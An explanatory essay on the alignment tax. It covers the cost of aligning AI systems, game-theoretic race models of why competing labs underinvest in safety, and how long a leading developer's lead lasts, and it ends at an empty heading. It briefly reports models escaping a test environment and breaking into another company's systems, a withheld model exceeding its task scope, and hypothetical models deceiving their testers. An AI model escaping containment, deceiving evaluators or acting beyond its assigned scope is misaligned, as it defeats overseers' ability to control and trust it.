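# Paying a large alignment tax through regulation, industry agreements, lead time or government projects

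## What is an alignment tax, and when is it large?

An alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an unaligned one of similar capability. "Aligned" is used here in a narrow sense that comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. In this sense, which researchers call intent alignment, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An aligned system may still buy the wrong groceries because it misread a request, but a system that pretends to help while pursuing some other goal is not aligned.

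LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where many alignment researchers publish, counts money, developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as part of the tax. The entry describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is total, aligning the system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry, the real tax probably falls somewhere in between.

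OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early case with published figures. In 2022 the company took GPT-3, a model that continued text but often ignored instructions, and trained it further on example answers written by people and on people's rankings of its outputs, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that the example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training, the initial training on a mass of text. The extra computation was therefore less than 2%, not counting the wages of the people who wrote and ranked the answers. The new model also scored lower on some public language tests. But OpenAI got a far more usable product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that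 human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

### Three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the capability a model loses compared with its unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' work, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into one aligned well enough to release.

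Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, several times the share based on computing costs alone. The time-to-deployment tax was about nine months the first time and fell to about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

Performance taxes are harder to put a number on, since a few lost points on a benchmark have no obvious price. Leike's answer is to ask how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when it runs, to win the lost performance back. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must generate four answers on a tenth of all tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike's essay has 40%, which counts all four runs on the harder tasks, although one of them would have happened anyway.)

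An alignment tax can also be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues ran the same evaluations on models with and without a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On coding tasks, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

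Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already drawn nearly the same distinctions by comparing a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. Leike's taxes match these almost one to one, since a performance tax hurts performance-competitiveness, a development tax hurts cost-competitiveness and a time-to-deployment tax hurts date-competitiveness. The match is imperfect because a developer can recover lost performance by paying for more computing, which turns a performance problem into a cost problem.

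Which of these forms of the tax is dangerous depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a project whose AI begins to improve itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. There, a rival system that takes 100 days longer to build loses, even if it is twice as capable and half the price. Kokotajlo also imagines a world economy that fills up with AI agents over several decades. In that case a delay of 100 days matters little, but a small, permanent handicap in cost or quality could decide whose systems prevail. These are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why a single percentage isn't enough to judge whether a tax is bearable.

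Leike himself was concerned with the ordinary market, where customers of language models can switch suppliers easily, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions, became more popular, though Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways. A monopolist would feel some of the same pressure, because with every day of delay it would lose revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model.

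Leike makes a large exception for AI systems that do alignment research, because they do not have to compete for customers. If the computing for that research would cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget. A tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could then be acceptable, provided that it does not compound from one generation of models to the next. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities.

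### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, meaning companies and governments accept the burden and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by favouring kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making the kinds developers want to build anyway easier to align. The EA Forum's entry on the subject divides paying the tax into persuading a single actor to pay it and helping a group of actors to pay it together.

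Christiano's own research aimed to reduce the tax, and *Desiderata for AI alignment* sets a demanding target for that work. He notes that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so he judges a method by how much the developer gives up to use it. He would call a method a success if the share of resources spent on alignment shrinks toward zero as systems grow more powerful. A method that costs $10 million on a $100 million system and $20 million on a $1 billion system is moving toward this goal, since the share falls from 10% to 2%. A method that takes 10% at every scale does not meet it. This is a strict form of the competitiveness requirement, which says that an alignment method is useful only if developers that adopt it can keep up with rivals that do not.

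Part of the case for the requirement is that it guards against self-deception. A proposal that forbids developers to use some technique X is clearly uncompetitive, but hardly anyone can say by how much. Researchers who allow a tax they think is probably small enough will tend to underestimate it.

The rest of the case is strategic. Christiano writes, "You can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques; we would need global coordination." If controlling an AI system makes it less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, and a careful developer's restraint will not stop others from building them. Regulation could prevent this within one country, though he calls even domestic enforcement a "huge headache". But a country that handicaps its own industry may be overtaken by a less prudent one. Race models, which describe developers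 trading safety for speed, formalize this reasoning.

The tax doesn't have to be zero, because Christiano expects that society will be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency. But he says that coordination gets harder as the loss grows. Lowering the tax can therefore partly substitute for a better agreement, and vice versa.

Companies now make the argument themselves. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. It called for shared standards so that the more cautious developer does not fall behind. OpenAI's interest in binding its rivals is a reason for some care with the claim about cost, for which the statement gives no figure.

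### How the tax changes with capability

A single percentage also hides how the tax can change as the technology does. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) proposes a curve instead. For each level of total investment in capability, the curve gives the total investment in safety needed to keep the technology safe, and the tax at that point is the ratio of the two. Some problems stay solved once a solution is found. For example, error-correcting codes deal with noisy signals for a small permanent loss of efficiency. Other problems, such as computer security, need new investment for as long as the underlying systems keep changing. Most technologies probably involve both kinds of problem.

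In an invented example, a developer that has spent $100 million on capability has weak models and needs only $1 million of safety work, a tax of 1%. By $10 billion, its models can deceive the people who test them and nobody has a reliable remedy, so it needs $5 billion of safety work, a tax of 50%. Research then produces a remedy that also works on later models. At $100 billion the developer needs $10 billion of safety work in total, a tax of 10%, and at $1 trillion it needs $50 billion, or 5%. Safety spending rises throughout, but after the remedy is found it falls as a percentage of capability spending.

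Suppose the developer had promised to spend a steady 10% on safety. That would have been more than enough at the start and at the end. But at the $10 billion mark, it would have done $1 billion of safety work and needed another $4 billion. It could stop adding capability until the safety work caught up, or continue without the missing work. A tax that looks modest on average can therefore require a long pause just when the models are most valuable.

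*Safety tax functions* gives reasons to expect such a hump. Weak technology needs little safety work, and mature technology needs only the routine application of known methods. In between, developers must do the research and apply it at the same time. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the difficulty of coordination depends most on the height of the peak, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and what level the tax settles at afterwards. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to live with, but one at which safety needs 1,000 times the investment in capability would take very serious coordination. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

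The curve also depends on how much risk people will tolerate. To use invented figures again, at the $10 billion mark, $1 billion of safety work might reduce the chance of disaster to one in ten, $5 billion to one in a hundred and $20 billion to one in a thousand. Two developers who agree on every technical fact could therefore estimate taxes that differ twentyfold because they accept different levels of risk. The curves for different levels of risk may lie far apart for AI, since nobody knows how hard the problem is, whereas they lie close together for a well-understood technology, where extra safety is mostly a matter of redundancy.

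A weakness of the model is that it treats safety as something money buys. Some safety work can begin only once models reach a certain capability, and some takes time however many people work on it. In those cases the developer has to accept months of delay.

### From a few percent to a year

Several alignment methods have a low tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one that adds synthetic data to the existing training mix, needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low tax, according to the paper. Ozzie Gooen argues in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that a method with a high tax per use can have a low tax overall if developers use it sparingly. For example, a method that multiplies the resources an action takes by 100, applied to one action in a thousand, adds only about 10% to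 the total. This works if developers can tell in advance which actions could end in catastrophe, so it works less well against a system whose dangerous steps look routine.

OpenAI reported a larger overhead in 2026. That summer, two of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Much of this overhead comes from containing and monitoring models whose alignment the company does not fully trust, so it is an alignment tax only in a broad sense. The 20% figure is twice the 10% that Leike thought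 might be prohibitive, but the two are not directly comparable because Leike meant the price customers see, and much of the monitoring covers training and testing inside the company.

In September OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This trade-off is a performance tax, since a model that stops to ask permission finishes less work. OpenAI chose to delay the release instead. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements generally slow its releases.

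Still, the delays with a stated length are only weeks long. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as independent of any safety incident. Under a large tax, a developer might have to hold back its best system for a year while rivals release theirs, or permanently give up a profitable way of training. For example, it might have to abandon large-scale reinforcement learning if that turned out to produce models that nobody could align. Reinforcement learning would then be Christiano's technique X, and the tax would be as hard to estimate as he warned.

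Whether a developer accepts an alignment tax depends on its situation as well as on the tax itself. The affordable tax is the largest alignment tax that developers could bear under a given arrangement without abandoning the safety measure. It may be low for a company acting alone. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company would no longer promise an open-ended pause by itself, although it later accepted a six-week delay.

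In the invented example above, a developer that can bear a tax of only 10% could not bear the 50% peak. Alignment methods with a smaller tax would lower the peak. Five arrangements might instead raise the tax that developers can bear: a lead over rivals, an agreement among companies, a law that binds every developer, a deal between states, and a government-run project.

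## Why do competing developers underpay for safety?

A developer that delays its AI system to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay. If the extra work prevents a disaster, its rivals benefit too, and in the meantime one of them may overtake it. Game theorists have modeled this reasoning, varying the number of competitors, what competitors know about one another and how much the winner gains. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes to fit these models to, so their numbers are only illustrative, but the models show which assumptions lead developers to spend too little on safety and which lead them to spend more.

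### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a team therefore considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

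A team that cuts its safety slightly is slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these two effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is more likely to lose anyway and has less reason to worry about causing a disaster in a race it would have won. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two such teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero, while five choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk.

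Knowing more about rivals increases the risk in this example. By the same formulas, the risk for two teams rises from zero to 33% if each knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. When capabilities are public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts its precautions to stay in front if a rival is close behind.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

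In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) turn this single choice into a race of many rounds. In their main example, two developers share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays 1 per round, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. If nobody detects unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. The first to finish also wins a prize of 10,000, but a developer that is always unsafe risks a setback that would make it lose everything.

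When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the analysis depends on two thresholds for the risk of a setback. Two unsafe developers split the prize just as two safe ones do, and they reach it 1.5 times as fast, but they may lose it to a setback. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, which makes speed itself a benefit, so both developers are better off safe if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe does better by being unsafe until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%.

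When the risk is between 33% and 78%, both developers cut corners even though both would prefer a race in which everyone was safe. With more competitors, this range grows until developers don't voluntarily choose safety at any level of risk, because at least one of them is likely to cut corners and win. The result depends on the prize being close. In a very long race, everyday income matters more and safe developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues also find cases in such races where more risk-taking would raise total welfare.

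### Would more computing power help?

If developers skimp on safety because computing power is scarce, cheaper computing might seem to be a remedy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that it helps only under a condition on how safety scales. In their model, developers divide computing between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (computing for performance)^β
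- safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. The exponent θ measures how much harder systems get to secure as they become more capable, so a high θ means a large alignment tax. If competitors are identical, cheaper computing raises safety only if θ is less than α/β.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that developers respond to a fall in the price of computing by quadrupling both budgets. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 41%. If θ is 1.5, they get about 29% worse, even though every developer spends four times as much on safety. Cheaper computing therefore raises the risk of disaster when stronger systems are much harder to align, which is the case most relevant to a large alignment tax.

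A subsidy to one developer can make the race very safe if it is so large that nobody else can compete, but a modest one may backfire. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that developers slightly behind may give up safety to catch up, so a small advantage for one developer can be worse than an even race.

### Gan's model of racing and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure how much competition speeds up development. The paper models a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing goes to capability research throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. If the labs go slower, safety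 researchers have learned more by the time the most dangerous systems arrive.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of equal value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all are level.

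Labs go faster than they would if they chose their speed jointly, for two reasons. One is this contest for the prize. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers its rivals' businesses as well as its own, but it considers only the danger to itself.

Gan combines the two in a "racing hurdle", the amount of danger that a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the period. The hurdle comes from three steps:

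1. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab simply because money now is worth more than money later.
2. The better chance of winning the prize is worth another 2.5%, so the lab gains 2.75% in all.
3. One lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that the same delay would remove if all three adopted it. The hurdle is therefore three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

In general, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start in the contest and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once, the hurdle falls to the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. This is because delaying everyone by a month leaves each lab's chance of the prize unchanged, and the labs together take all the danger into account. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times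 as much safety in return for a month's delay (what Gan calls the "value of a month") as the same labs would under a common rule.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
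| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Progress continues because the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. The delay is 51 months, far longer than any company has so far accepted by itself. Yet the labs would choose it purely to maximize their joint profits, since Gan's calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. A rule that limited the delay to a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

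Requiring labs to devote more computing to safety reduces risk much less if no rule limits their speed. If every lab must devote a quarter of its computing to safety, the chance of catastrophe under racing falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%. Without that rule, racing labs put the remaining 75% of their computing into capability research, because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous to them. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will not slow the race.

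In Gan's model, labs also speed up when alignment methods improve. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so reducing the alignment tax still helps in this model.

One lab's restraint does little to reduce the risk. If a single lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of this improvement comes from the careful lab no longer adding much danger itself. Under the model's formula, the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted. Rivals might even speed up, because when the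 prize is smaller relative to the rest of the business, a little restraint by one lab makes the others go faster.

The number of labs also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms and find that the firms move resources from safety to speed. Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which every additional lab has its own computing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Each firm would be better off if none reached it, but staying out would not stop the others.

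### How far to trust Gan's numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model that come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of companies and an estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40% come from the same example. Gan assumes the size of the prize, the growth of computing, and the shares spent on safety (5%) and capability research (50%), then sets the strength of the contest so that three racing labs choose that 50%. The model therefore estimates how much labs racing this fast would slow under a common rule, but it cannot show that they are racing this fast.

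The level of danger changes the size of the result more than its direction. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is 6.9 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. The cause of the racing is less certain. In the main case, removing the contest before the externality closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% in the less dangerous case.

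The model does not fit some inputs. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on a 50% research share. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so a slow lab spends more time exposed to it. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could than by matching them. The fit also fails if a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than from training stronger ones.

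It fails again if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians below that, at 5–10%, although those surveys were not about a rapid takeoff in particular. Labs would still race at such low risks, because discounting and the externality are enough to push the capability share of their computing past 50% without any contest. If the strength of the contest stays at its original value, labs in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their computing into capability research.

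A more basic limit is that each lab fixes its research share once and for all. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond.

### Rivals who can watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below a steadily rising safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race or practise pacing, which means slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up.

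If the danger is low, racing is stable and pacing is not. If the danger is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. In between, both outcomes are stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down alone gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

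In this model, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth. In Gan's model, labs instead respond to better safety methods by speeding up, which offsets part of the safety gain. The results differ because only firms in the first model can reward each other's restraint. Safety progress may therefore make it easier for labs that are able to cooperate to keep doing so.

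Hidden capabilities weaken that cooperation. Suppose firms see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. If models stay hidden for six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that secretly races can gain three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the delay could be shortened by an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has employee-like access to a company's systems and reports on models still under development.

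This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals raises the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once. A leader can use the information only to work out how much safety it can keep without losing its lead, and a rival cannot answer restraint with restraint. In a race that lasts for years, the ability to answer is likely to matter more, which favours transparency. But transparency can also do harm. In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection must become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

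### How people behave in a race

Most of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had people play a version of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half steps. Each round had the same payoffs as in the 2019 game. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

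The winner received 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this loss depended on how often the player had chosen the unsafe option, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices.

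Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64.0%, about a third of a standard deviation higher. But that group had a different mix of nationalities, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once regressions controlled for nationality and other traits.

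The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis of 338 participants. In the strongest finding, which concerns imitation, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one, in a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step by which a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent were instead estimated to take more risks when ahead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless.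 Its players also risked only their own small winnings, whereas an AI developer might endanger everyone.

### Could competition reward safety?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that competition can also encourage safety, which he calls a "race to the top". If a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, customers may come to expect the same from others, talented staff may prefer to work there, and rivals may copy its practices to avoid looking irresponsible. If this is right, the company recovers some of what it spends on safety, and the alignment tax is smaller than it appears.

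Some markets do reward safety. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a fast but unsafe self-driving car, so makers of self-driving cars face little or no trade-off between performance and safety. InstructGPT was a similar case, since it became more useful as it became better aligned. Customers can notice these improvements, but they cannot easily tell that a developer has spent a year checking whether its model is concealing its goals.

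The game of Han and colleagues allows a more direct test because it includes a penalty for a bad reputation. In each round, others may discover a developer's unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing from the market in that round. This penalty limits unsafe behaviour in long races but hardly matters when the final prize is close and very large. With a market worth 4 per round, a race of 100 rounds offers at most 400 in sales, compared with a prize of 10,000. Extending the penalty through all later rounds doesn't change the result for short races. The test's weakness is that a developer caught working unsafely can still collect the prize. Reputation would matter much more if customers or governments could withhold it. They probably could if the prize were a dominant share of an ordinary market, but probably not if it were an AI system able to outcompete everyone without their cooperation.

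Gan's model does not test the argument directly, because it leaves customer revenue out of what the labs earn. It does show how much the risk could fall if the argument were true. In the model, if buyers cared half as much about who arrived first, racing labs would take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. That reduction is nearly as large as the one from a common rule with a year's delay, and it requires no agreement.

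But a race to the top needs a careful company at the frontier, and that company adds to the competition. In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. All of Gan's labs are equally careful, so a real company with better practices might add less danger. Still, its example would have to improve the others' behaviour enough to make up for the extra competition. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but helping one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often makes the race more dangerous, because the rivals take more risks to keep up.

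Imitation is the best evidence for Amodei's view. Participants in the race experiment were also more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had been safe. Companies may well copy one another's evaluations, published safety policies and research teams in the same way, because these cost little compared with revenue and outsiders can see them. A long delay costs much more to copy, and a rival gains the most from another company's delay by continuing development. Even Anthropic, whose reputation depends on caution more than most companies' reputations do, gave up its promise of an open-ended pause.

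## How much safety can a leading developer buy with its lead?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while and still be first. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has said companies could use the time to fix weaknesses in monitoring and in the isolated environments where models train, do alignment research, study what happens inside models, and improve their tests.

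How long a leading developer can slow down for safety and still stay ahead depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A developer that is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its rival's pace stays ahead for L/(1 − r) months. With a six-month lead, it can stop completely for six months or run at half speed for twelve. If a safety measure slows it by only a fifth, the lead lasts thirty months.

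In each of these cases the developer gives up six months of progress and can choose only how to spread that loss over time. During a full stop, it builds nothing more dangerous. Slowing to half speed gives its researchers more time and newer models to study, but each new model may bring new dangers.

The formula assumes that the rival keeps a steady pace and does not copy or steal the leader's work. Both assumptions are doubtful. If AI tools doubled the rival's pace, a developer that stopped with a six-month lead would lose that lead in three months. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals.

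### How large are the leads?

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker reported these estimates from the essay in which Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay.

One developer can quickly overtake another. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. It can also be hard to tell which developer is ahead. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, one analyst calculated that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #3*.

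Estimates of the American lead over China depend on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, as Business Today (2026) reports. That figure comes from Arena scores, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Voters may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal on long or difficult tasks, and a percentage doesn't show how much time a leader could spend on safety. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind.

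A developer's lead can also be measured on a dangerous skill, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and released them to the public in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could exploit vulnerabilities nearly as well by October. The gap was therefore about eight months from when Anthropic first had the models, but only four from their public release.

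Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index was eight points, which would take about seven months to cover at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year. The shorter lag suggests that the frontier moved faster in 2026 or advanced in jumps.

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have far more powerful models that they have not released. Their lead over companies that are holding back less may be larger than these comparisons suggest, but a developer deciding whether to slow down does not know what its rivals have yet to release.

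For a company acting alone, the lead that matters is over the nearest competitor that would keep going, which is usually a few months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt's plan for a leading company assumes a lead of two to nine months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The measured leads between American companies are all shorter than that.

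### What shortens a lead

Rivals can copy a model by collecting its answers and training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Copying shortens a lead while the leader keeps releasing models, but it can also reduce how much of the lead a slowdown uses up. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* argues that a slowdown by American companies would probably slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies often reproduce American capabilities instead of advancing the frontier. L/(1 − r) is too pessimistic for a rival that relies on copying, since such a rival soon runs out of new models to copy. The formula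 is about right for a rival such as Google, which does its own frontier research.

Theft is worse for the leader, because a rival that steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gets the whole model at once. Stronger security therefore protects a lead as well as the public. Published research also helps followers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic attributes identifiable gains behind Mythos to human research but has not made the details public. This secrecy preserves Anthropic's lead but makes the company's account harder to check.

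### Can export controls make a lead longer?

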